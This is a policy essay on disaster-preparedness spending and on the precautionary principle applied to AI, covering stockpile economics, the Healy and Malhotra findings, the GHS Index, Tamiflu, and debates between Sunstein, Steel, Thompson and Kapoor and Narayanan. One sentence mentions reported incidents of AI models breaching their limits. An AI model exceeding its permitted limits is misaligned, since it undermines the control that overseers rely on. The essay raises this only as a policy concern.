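Some money has gone to defences against AI-related threats. Bernardi and colleagues cite the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's research agencies for defence and health, paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA reported that in August 2025 the finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about 150 dollars a task. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit foundation would commit 25 billion dollars to health research and what it called AI resilience. This was a statement of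 intent, and OpenAI did not specify how the money would be split, so it is unclear how much equipment or training anyone will receive. Finding flaws with AI is also cheaper than the rest of the job, because someone at each hospital still has to install the repair.

### How a stockpile earns its cost

A stockpile costs money every year and is useful only in some of them. Let *p* be the chance in a given year of an emergency that requires the stock, and *V* the loss that the stock would then avert. Let *C* be the purchase price, *T* the shelf life in years and *S* the yearly cost of storage. Leaving interest aside, the stock is worth buying when

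*p* × *V* > *C* / *T* + *S*.

Suppose a government buys 100 million respirators at 1 dollar each. They last five years and cost 5 million dollars a year to store, so the stock costs 25 million dollars a year. If it would avert 2 billion dollars of losses in a severe outbreak, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an outbreak exceeds 1.25 percent, or one in 80. Officials can use this calculation without knowing the exact probability, because they only have to judge whether it is above or below one in 80.

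Rotation makes the stock cheaper. If the government sells the oldest fifth to hospitals each year for what it cost, and buys new respirators with the money, it pays only for storage. The stock is then worth keeping even if the yearly chance of an outbreak is as low as one in 400. Rotation works for goods that hospitals use every day, but not for smallpox vaccine, which has hardly any buyers in ordinary times.

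The loss averted, *V*, is the hardest number to estimate, because factories would respond to an emergency even without a stockpile. The stockpile has to cover the shortfall until they catch up. If hospitals need 50 million respirators a week, factories can supply 10 million, and expanding production takes 12 weeks, the shortfall is 480 million respirators. If a contract paying manufacturers to keep spare machines ready cut the delay to six weeks, the shortfall would halve. Paying for idle machines may therefore be cheaper than stockpiling more respirators. Imports are an unreliable substitute, since other countries will want the same goods in the same weeks.

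The choice between a general and a specific stock depends on how much officials know about which threat is likely. Suppose they fear five airborne diseases, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking out in a given year. A drug that works against one of them would avert 1 billion dollars of losses if that disease broke out, while respirators would avert 300 million dollars in an outbreak of any of the five. The drug's expected benefit is 10 million dollars a year, and the respirators' is 15 million. If officials then learn that one disease has a 4 percent chance and each of the others a quarter of a percent, a drug for the likely disease is worth 40 million dollars a year. The respirators are still worth 15 million, because the total risk is the same.

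A general stock is therefore better to buy when the threat is unknown, and a specific one becomes better as knowledge of the threat improves. This is a numerical version of Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation. Even a general stock helps only in some emergencies. Respirators help a hospital during an outbreak, but it needs backups to restore locked computers. Trained coordinators, emergency funds and spare electrical power are useful in more kinds of emergency, although they may help less in each.

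Some preparations may also be useful often. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex, closely connected systems combine in ways designers cannot foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems should produce more of these accidents. If Jackson is right, *p* is high for small and medium incidents, and a company would use its backups and practised staff in most years. He bases his forecast on an analogy and a collection of news stories, and does not estimate the rate of incidents. But backups also protect against fires, faulty disks and careless employees, so they are easy to justify even if he is wrong.

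### What American disaster spending achieved

The best-known estimate of the value of disaster preparation comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra combined records of federal disaster spending, storm and earthquake damage, and presidential votes for nearly every county in the United States. They tested whether a county suffered less damage than usual after receiving more preparedness money, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions at each election.

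Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars a cycle, so that reduction was worth about 49 million dollars, while 1 percent of the preparedness budget was only 6.7 million. Each dollar spent therefore averted about 7.37 dollars of damage in one cycle. After adding the benefits in later cycles, reduced for interest and for wear on flood defences, they estimated a total of about 15 dollars.

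The figure is an average, and governments tend to build the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably achieve less. The figure counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives the spending saved. Because nobody assigned the money to counties at random, some other change in the counties that received it could explain part of the effect.

Much of the preparedness money in the same study went to flood control, beach protection and similar works, which are prevention, so the 15-dollar figure is not good evidence for emergency teams. Healy and Malhotra separately examined spending meant to improve the response, such as training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes, and found no significant effect on damage. Training could still be useful, because well-trained crews mostly save people, whom the damage figures omit, and can't do much for a flooded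 field. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the other spending.

The National Institute of Building Sciences (2020), which Congress chartered, reached similar figures using a different method. It estimated the costs and benefits of making American buildings and utilities more resistant to floods, wind, earthquakes and fire.

| Measure | Estimated saving per dollar |
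|---|---|
| Adopting current building codes | 11 dollars |
| Federal grants for mitigation since 1995 | 6 dollars |
| Designing new buildings beyond the code | 4 dollars |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | 4 dollars |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | 4 dollars |

The grants cost 27 billion dollars and should eventually save 160 billion. Building codes save the most per dollar because following them during construction adds only about 1 percent to the cost compared with 1990 standards. Strengthening a finished building costs much more. The National Institute of Building Sciences has changed its estimates over time, and ENR, a construction magazine, notes that its ratio of savings to cost for federal grants was 4 to 1 in 2005. Some of the work's funders have an interest in a high ratio. The institute discloses that they included FEMA, the federal agency that gives out such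 grants, and the International Code Council, which publishes building codes.

These ratios are also about prevention. They don't include government warning systems or companies' plans for staying in business, which are the items closest to response capacity. Both may be excellent value, but the institute lists them among the questions it has yet to answer.

The difference between building codes and later repairs is the result that applies best to AI. Making a program secure usually costs less while engineers are writing it than after thousands of hospitals have installed it. The dollar figures apply poorly, because floods and storms recur and engineers can estimate how often a wall will be useful and how high the water will come. AI-related attacks have no comparable record, and attackers can look for weaknesses that nobody has protected.

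### Pandemic scores and pandemic deaths

COVID-19 tested the preparations countries had made before it began. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce it. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes the index as having 140 questions in six categories, which cover health systems and political conditions as well as epidemic plans.

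In one of the first comparisons, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, researchers expected countries with higher scores on the index to have fewer deaths per million by July 2020. They instead found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. A second preparedness score did no better. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to test the index against the pandemic reached similar conclusions.

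Differences in reporting and age distorted these comparisons. Countries with good laboratories and registries counted more of their dead, while some countries with weak testing reported only a fiftieth or a hundredth of theirs. Rich countries also have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. For the undercount, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths in 2020 and 2021 beyond the number expected in normal times. For age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. A country with 10,000 excess deaths that would have had 20,000 at American rates scores 0.5, meaning its excess death rate was half that of the United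 States after adjusting for age.

Adjusting for age changed the correlation between index scores and excess deaths from 0.11, which is close to zero, to −0.39, so that higher scores went with fewer deaths. The relationship remained when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a separate analysis, reports the same shift as death rates were corrected for missing data and then for age. In the fully corrected figures, a score 10 points higher went with a death rate about 10 percent lower after 300 days, though the range of uncertainty extended to no effect.

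Among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. An evaluation in the first months of a long emergency may therefore reflect where the virus arrived first more than how well countries coped.

The corrected result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead of their main ones. They suggest this is because those estimates depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths, a reasonable explanation but one that also supports their conclusion. The GHS Index website confirms that some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers. Data on other diseases provide some independent support. PHCC, a public health communication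 centre in New Zealand, reports that before the pandemic the share of deaths from communicable disease fell by 4.8 percent for every 10 points on the index.

A more serious difficulty is that high scores may simply identify rich, well-governed countries. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. The paper concludes that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries. The sample was small once divided, and it leaned towards richer countries because poorer ones often lack monthly death records.

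The table shows how some parts of the index correlated with the age-adjusted death ratio in the study by Ledesma and colleagues. These correlations give an idea of which preparations mattered.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | Yes |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 | Yes |
| Openness of surveillance data | −0.31 | Yes |
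| Emergency planning | −0.27 | Yes |
| Exercising the plans | −0.12 | No |
| Medical supplies and deployment of staff | −0.11 | No |
| Running an emergency operation | −0.03 | No |

The parts of the index closest to a stockpile or a drill did worst. That is a reason to doubt that supplies and exercises matter most, but the measurements are crude. The index scores countries from public documents, which can report an exercise without showing whether anyone learned from it. Stockpiled respirators may also achieve little if a government can't distribute them. Jang and colleagues found that early detection and a country's general political and social conditions had the clearest links with lower mortality in 2021, while hospital capacity had a weaker link than they expected.

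These findings apply almost directly to a pathogen made with the help of AI, because the same laboratories and hospitals would have to handle it. The main difference is that its maker could choose traits that defeat existing tests or vaccines. The evidence offers only an analogy for software attacks. Still, a ministry that can't pay its staff or keep a list of its computers will probably gain little from an expensive stockpile of security tools.

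### American masks and British Tamiflu

A stockpile can fail even after a government has decided to build one. The United States keeps drugs and equipment in the Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials sent out about 85 million N95 respirators from it and never replaced most of them. Budgets were tight in the following years, and much of the money went to drugs and vaccines against specific weapons such as anthrax and smallpox, which had few other buyers. By March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million simpler surgical masks. The health department estimated that this was roughly 1 percent of what the country would need for a year of severe pandemic.

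The respirator stock had worked in 2009, but the response used it up. In the earlier formula's terms, the government paid *C* once and treated the purchase as finished. The decision to favour anthrax vaccine can be defended, since hospitals buy their own respirators and nobody else would have bought the vaccine. But hospitals kept only small stocks to save money, and respirators, the more general item, ran out.

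From 2006 the United Kingdom spent about 424 million pounds stockpiling the influenza drug Tamiflu, which the government hoped would keep people out of hospital. It later wrote off 74 million pounds' worth, mainly because the health service had not kept proper records of how it stored the drug during the 2009 pandemic. In 2014 Jefferson and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical trials, using the manufacturers' full trial reports, which they had spent years trying to obtain. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting in some patients. People who took it as a preventive were less likely to develop symptoms, but the review found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

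Defenders of the purchase reply that the trials mostly enrolled healthy people with ordinary seasonal influenza, so too few became seriously ill for the trials to detect a benefit. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues pooled the data again and found 63 percent fewer hospital admissions among treated patients whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. Roche, which makes the drug, funded that work through an outside group. Buying Tamiflu may still have been reasonable despite this uncertainty. In 2006 a deadly form of bird flu was spreading, no vaccine for a pandemic strain was available, and a drug with a moderate chance of saving many lives could be worth several hundred million pounds. The avoidable error was buying so much of it without seeing all the trial results.

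A buyer of AI defences can make the same error. A government might buy a tool that detects AI-written text or hidden intruders because its vendor reports excellent results, then discover during an attack that the tests were easy. Independent trials before a large purchase would reduce that risk. Decay is likely to be a greater problem than it was for Tamiflu. A sealed drug can remain potent for years, and governments test old batches to see whether they can extend the expiry date, but a detector built for last year's AI models may be useless against this year's. Respirators don't have this weakness, because an AI model can't change the size of the particles that a filter catches.

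### Why governments neglect preparation

Healy and Malhotra offer an explanation for why governments leave stockpiles empty. They found that voters rewarded a president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Raising relief in a county from $1 a person to $10 gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote at any amount, even when the projects were large or when a president started and finished them within one term.

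Only relief that went directly to individuals won votes. Money for clearing debris or repairing public buildings did not, so the type of benefit seems to matter as well as its timing. A farmer who gets a cheque for ruined crops knows it came from the government, but a homeowner can't observe the flood that a wall prevented.

Federal spending favoured disaster relief, which won votes, over preparedness. In the years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it spent 5 cents, or about 1 cent excluding a new fire department programme aimed mostly at terrorism. Healy and Malhotra calculated that in the period before the 2000 election, one more dollar of preparedness per person would have cost $291 million and produced a net gain of about $4 billion. They assumed that the extra dollar would have been as productive as the average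 one, which they admit is optimistic.

A disaster changes this, but only for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and pumps as one of the two most important tasks in rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters put flood protection first. The two polls may have worded the question differently, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to improve the levees and planned to finish in 1978, but it postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

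Other researchers think that voters are less short-sighted than this suggests. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a survey-based study in *Political Behavior*, whose findings suggest that people resist this spending because they lack information about its benefits, rather than experience with disasters. If so, politicians could win support by explaining what the money buys. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate how much the public already cares. Both accounts are compatible with the election results, because people can favour flood walls in a survey and still choose a president for other reasons.

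There is also some evidence that a government can make preparation popular. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave American communities grants of 500,000 or 1 million dollars and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to spend them. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the governing party's vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

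Jackson argues that countries and companies compete on what they gain from AI minus the cost of accidents, which gives them a reason to prepare even if nobody thanks them for it. A country that gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to incidents ends up behind one that gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. On this view, preparation makes a country more competitive, so a finance ministry might protect spending on it. The argument is sensible for frequent, moderate incidents, whose costs appear in each year's accounts. It is weaker for a rare catastrophe, because an unprepared country will look more successful every year until one happens.

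Political neglect probably carries over to AI better than the dollar figures do, because it depends on how voters treat prevented harm, whatever the source. A hospital that restores its records within a day will not make the news. Healy and Malhotra note an exception to this neglect: the United States spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 2001. Passengers see security checks every time they fly, and governments may similarly favour visible AI measures, such as a new crisis centre, over lists of old software. One remedy is to use the months after an incident to pass laws that pay for replacement automatically. Californians did something like this in 2006, when 64 percent voted for a bond measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control.

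Steady funding can also create false confidence. Geographers have long observed that people build more houses behind levees, so a flood that overtops one does more damage. The United States had the highest score in the GHS Index before COVID-19, and its government could easily have taken that as evidence that the country was ready. In AI policy, a minister who has bought backups for every hospital may be more willing to let dangerous models spread. Defenders of preparation answer that the problem is counting equipment instead of testing it. If each hospital had to restore its records from the backup once a year and report how many hours that took, the minister would at least know how well the backups worked.

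## Precautionary restrictions and the arguments for and against them

Backups, respirators and drills help people cope with harm from AI models, but they don't change the models. Some people think this is not enough and want governments to restrict the models before anyone has shown that they cause the feared harm. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents included some form of it.

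### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The precautionary principle has many versions, which differ greatly in what they require. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) arranges them from weak to strong.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government may act before it has proof of harm. Governments adopted this version at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, agreeing that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this, but still finds it useful because some people demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

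The strong version of the precautionary principle requires governments to strictly regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. In his shorter account for the Cato Institute, Sunstein adds that this version also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and that it reverses the burden of proof. In 2002, for example, the president of Friends of the Earth told the US Senate that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

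Other versions apply only to catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one by the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, whose eight conditions define what counts as a catastrophe, what officials must know before they act and which precautions they may take. Another, by Martin Peterson, rules out any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every option, because people can imagine nearly any choice leading to disaster. Most philosophers therefore require the possible disaster to meet a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement".

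Each version of the precautionary principle combines a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, which Steel calls a tripod in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The tripod is useful for reading proposals about AI because two people who both favour "precaution" may disagree about all three parts.

### What the versions would require of AI developers

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle by the measure the government takes. The table applies them to AI and adds one for catastrophes.

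| Version | General rule | What it could mean for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion (weak) | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Regulators may require tests before anyone has proved harm |
| Margin of safety | Keep activity below the level at which harm is expected | Developers stop well short of abilities that testers consider dangerous |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the risk is negligible | Every developer adopts the strongest known protections against misuse |
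| Prohibitory (strong) | Ban the activity unless its proponents show that the risk is negligible | No training or release without evidence of safety |
| Catastrophe only | Apply strict measures only to plausible catastrophes | Strict measures only for models that might help to cause mass deaths |

People who want strict AI rules usually propose one of four measures. Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model, and the regulator can attach conditions or withdraw the permission. A proof-of-safety rule requires the developer to meet a set standard before release. A ban on open weights stops the developer from publishing a model's parameters but still allows it to sell access to the model. A moratorium on training stops developers from building models above some limit, such as an amount of computing power, for a fixed period or until they meet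 a condition.

The weak version permits all four measures but requires none of them. The strong version could require all four for every model, including one that only recommends films, because someone can always describe a possible harm. The catastrophe version would require none of them for that model, but it could lead to a moratorium on the most capable models if officials thought training them might itself be catastrophic.

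### Who wants which restriction

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks, which is much narrower than the American administration's "super intelligence". In Steel's terms, the harm is human extinction or a loss of control, the evidence is the lack of a scientific consensus on safety, and the precaution is a ban. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask for an international halt, enforced by monitoring large collections of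 AI chips.

Other advocates would let the leading companies continue but try to keep dangerous abilities away from everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for a nonproliferation policy aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smugglers, and protect the parameters of the most capable models from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious users, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect voluntary industry pauses to work, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance.

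Some restrictions are already voluntary. Thompson (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the general public because it considered the model too dangerous. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since proposed waiting periods. A company's own restriction is easier to adopt than a licensing law, but it binds only that company and lasts only as long as the company wants.

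### The case for restricting first

The argument for restriction has four main premises, and people can accept some of them without the others.

One premise of the case for precautionary restrictions is that some harms are irreversible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends precaution on climate change by comparing two worst cases. If governments act and the danger isn't real, they have spent money that they could have used better. If they do nothing and the danger is real, survival on Earth may become very difficult. She thinks the second outcome is so much worse that governments should act even though nobody can say how probable the disaster is.

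The same comparison is harder to make for AI, because a needless restriction could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A restricted model might have helped to find a drug, and the deaths of patients who needed it would also be irreversible. McKinnon's argument works best when the feared harm is even worse than those deaths. It does not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention, which applies even when the exact odds are known.

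Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible, while a developer that holds back can still release it later. This gives some reason to wait even if the model is probably harmless, although waiting hurts every researcher and small firm that would have used it.

A second premise is that harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond. Some support for it comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute opposes most restrictions. They expect AI to change most workplaces slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise their work, but they point out that an attacker can skip that process. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears to find a flaw that a hospital may need months to repair.

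Advocates of restriction also argue that the developer knows more about its model than the public does, because it has tested the model and outsiders often see only what it chooses to publish. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, the developer may prefer not to look for dangers, since any it found would be evidence against it. Requiring the developer to show safety before it can sell the product gives it a reason to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument for making the developer do the research to Alessandra Arcuri. The argument is convincing even if the developer does not yet know whether its model is dangerous, because it is better placed than anyone else to find out.

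The last premise is that whoever creates a danger should carry the burden of proof. Defenders mean that the developer must meet a stated standard, though critics often take them to mean that the developer must prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. Most of the disagreement is about where to set the standard. Arcuri would divide the burden, so that people who want a restriction must first produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and the developer must then supply information about the product.

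Even a modest safety standard is hard to meet through testing. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users later made 100 million similar attempts, that bound would still allow up to about 100,000 successes. Real attackers also invent methods that testers never tried. A standard of negligible risk could therefore keep every general-purpose model off the market, while a less strict one would let through models that someone will eventually misuse.

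It is also unclear who creates the danger when a person misuses a tool. A polluting factory causes the harm itself, but an AI model usually harms people only after a criminal decides to use it. This difference weakens the moral case for putting the whole burden on the developer, though it matters less when the model itself breaches its limits, as in the control incidents that American agencies described in October 2026.

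### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle because it gives no guidance, not because it leads to too much regulation. Restrictions create risks too, so if any possible risk is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid restricting that activity. Doing nothing is also risky, so the principle forbids that as well.

His examples come from ordinary regulation. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from unsafe ones but keeps useful ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The Clinton administration proposed lowering the limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than 200 million dollars a year. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from 5 to 112 a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the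 cost of treating water was forcing some local suppliers to close, and that their customers were digging private wells with even more arsenic.

He attributes the principle's popularity partly to loss aversion. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so they notice a new danger more readily than a benefit they never received. They also tend to look at one risk at a time. For example, someone who says that precaution requires a ban on nuclear power has usually ignored the risks of coal.

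The objection applies well to AI models that find software flaws. A licensing rule that keeps such a model from the public keeps it from criminals, but also from hospitals and software firms that could use it to find their own flaws. Criminals may then find the same flaws with a foreign or stolen model. The strong version would forbid both releasing the model, because of the attacks it might enable, and withholding it, because of the attacks it might have prevented.

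Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify more research, better evidence might justify telling the public, and stronger evidence might justify controls. An AI regulator could follow the same steps by funding tests, publishing the results and restricting a model only if the results were bad. However, the restrictions would come too late if the first strong evidence of harm were an incident that killed thousands of people.

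### Replies from Gardiner and Steel

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. In past cases such as asbestos, waiting for proof did far more harm than acting early would have. This is a fair answer to the claim that precaution always leads to paralysis, but a government still has to work out which risk is larger in each new case.

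Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option is worth 7 in the better case and 6 in the worse, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option to avoid the 5. But if the better case has a 99 percent chance, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second is worth 14.9.

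Gardiner uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, only when four conditions hold: officials have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions because the premium is small and the loss of a house would be intolerable. Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis does not apply, since the cautious option must itself have an acceptable worst outcome.

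The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. People who expect new medicines and faster growth care a great deal about losing them to a moratorium, while people who expect extinction think no growth is worth the risk. Gardiner's rule shows where they disagree but cannot settle it. In a related criticism, Steel argues that the four conditions describe decisions so easy that several other rules would give the same answer, whereas real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's approach and argues that a mixture of practices from navigation matches people's ideas of precaution better than any single principle does.

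Maximin can even count against a restriction that might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that an iron compound might save, although the iron would harm animals that drink the water. He scores the loss of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Adding the iron and losing the lake anyway would total −17, which is worse than losing the lake alone, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. Doing nothing is 7 points worse than adding the iron if the iron would have saved the lake. Adding the iron is only 5 points worse than doing nothing if it is unnecessary or fails, so minimax regret favours adding it.

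A restriction on AI is certain to cause some losses and may not work. If a foreign developer could publish an equally dangerous model, the worst case under a ban is the catastrophe plus the losses from the ban. An advocate who wants to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, therefore has to show both that the catastrophe is possible and that the restriction will prevent it.

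Steel offers a more general repair. He keeps the weak version as a rule that governments may not use any decision method that lets uncertainty delay action indefinitely. He then requires the precaution to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. For Steel, a plausibility threshold alone would not be enough, because the side effects of a ban may also be plausible.

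The tests give different results for different rules about AI. A rule that bans any model that could plausibly lead to serious cyberattacks fails the test of consistency, because withholding a model from defenders could plausibly lead to serious cyberattacks too. A rule that bans the release of any model that could plausibly help someone start a pandemic that kills millions is probably consistent. The ban might delay some medicines, but it is much harder to argue that it could start a pandemic of that size. The rule would still fail if the withheld model were the only realistic source of a vaccine.

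The efficiency test is also demanding. A moratorium on all training would pass only if no less burdensome measure, such as removing dangerous biological abilities or screening DNA orders, gave enough protection. Steel's revision of the precautionary principle is the most useful answer to Sunstein because it replaces a slogan with questions that officials can try to answer. The tests don't determine how much protection is enough, so officials still have to decide that.

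### Thompson's case that AI is abnormal

Some advocates of restriction rely less on the precautionary principle than on a claim about AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI is a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, cars or the internet. He admires their work and thinks their view fits much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and the number of radiologist jobs was still rising, though many people had expected AI to replace radiologists.

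Thompson then asks what would follow if they were wrong. Many technologists expect AI systems to write better AI systems, which would then write better ones still. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 percent. Abilities might then appear faster than laws and institutions could adapt, and the first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage. Thompson observes that cars also changed the world, but they did not develop dangerous new abilities on their own. He thinks most arguments about AI policy come from disagreement over whether AI is normal in this sense.

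According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson sides with the view that AI is abnormal, citing threats from hacking and biology and dangerous abilities that emerge without even the developer expecting them. He can understand a government that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, as well as one that treats AI as abnormal and writes extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling dangerous products.

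Thompson's strongest point is about emergence. Targeted precaution needs a known pathway to harm, and nobody can screen for an ability that nobody has thought of. Wildavsky also assumed that people can't foresee every danger, and concluded that societies should keep their resources for whatever happens. Thompson draws the opposite conclusion because he is less confident that people will be able to try again after a failure. His case for any particular restriction is much less developed. He does not say which models a government should hold back or what evidence would lead it to release them, so a reader could accept his description of AI and still not know whether to favour licensing or a moratorium.

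### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that extraordinary intervention needs an unusually strong justification. They treat its three features (acting on anticipated harm, burdening people not responsible for it, and bypassing normal government) as matters of degree. The more strongly a measure shows these features, the higher the standard it should meet, and the standard is higher still if a less restrictive measure would work. They do not rule out precaution. For example, they regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, but they object to using such measures as the main defence.

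Kapoor and Narayanan mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping those weapons in few hands has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material, which is hard to make and which inspectors can look for. AI needs no such material. Researchers everywhere know the basic methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

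Kapoor and Narayanan then argue that if a restriction gains only a few months, governments should use those months to improve resilience. If it is supposed to last, it has to become much stricter, because governments must also close each new route to the same ability. They would have to license models, limit open weights and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of nonproliferation where they would stop. They add that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, so each new one could bring another round of emergency powers. This argument is partly a slippery slope, since a legislature can write limits and an expiry date into a law. But it is fair to ask anyone who proposes a ban without describing how to enforce it where the restrictions would stop.

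Nonproliferation is also brittle, in their view, because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defence. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that they propose three barriers, with controls on chips, stolen parameters and malicious users. But an equally capable open-weight model would bypass most of these controls, and running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training one.

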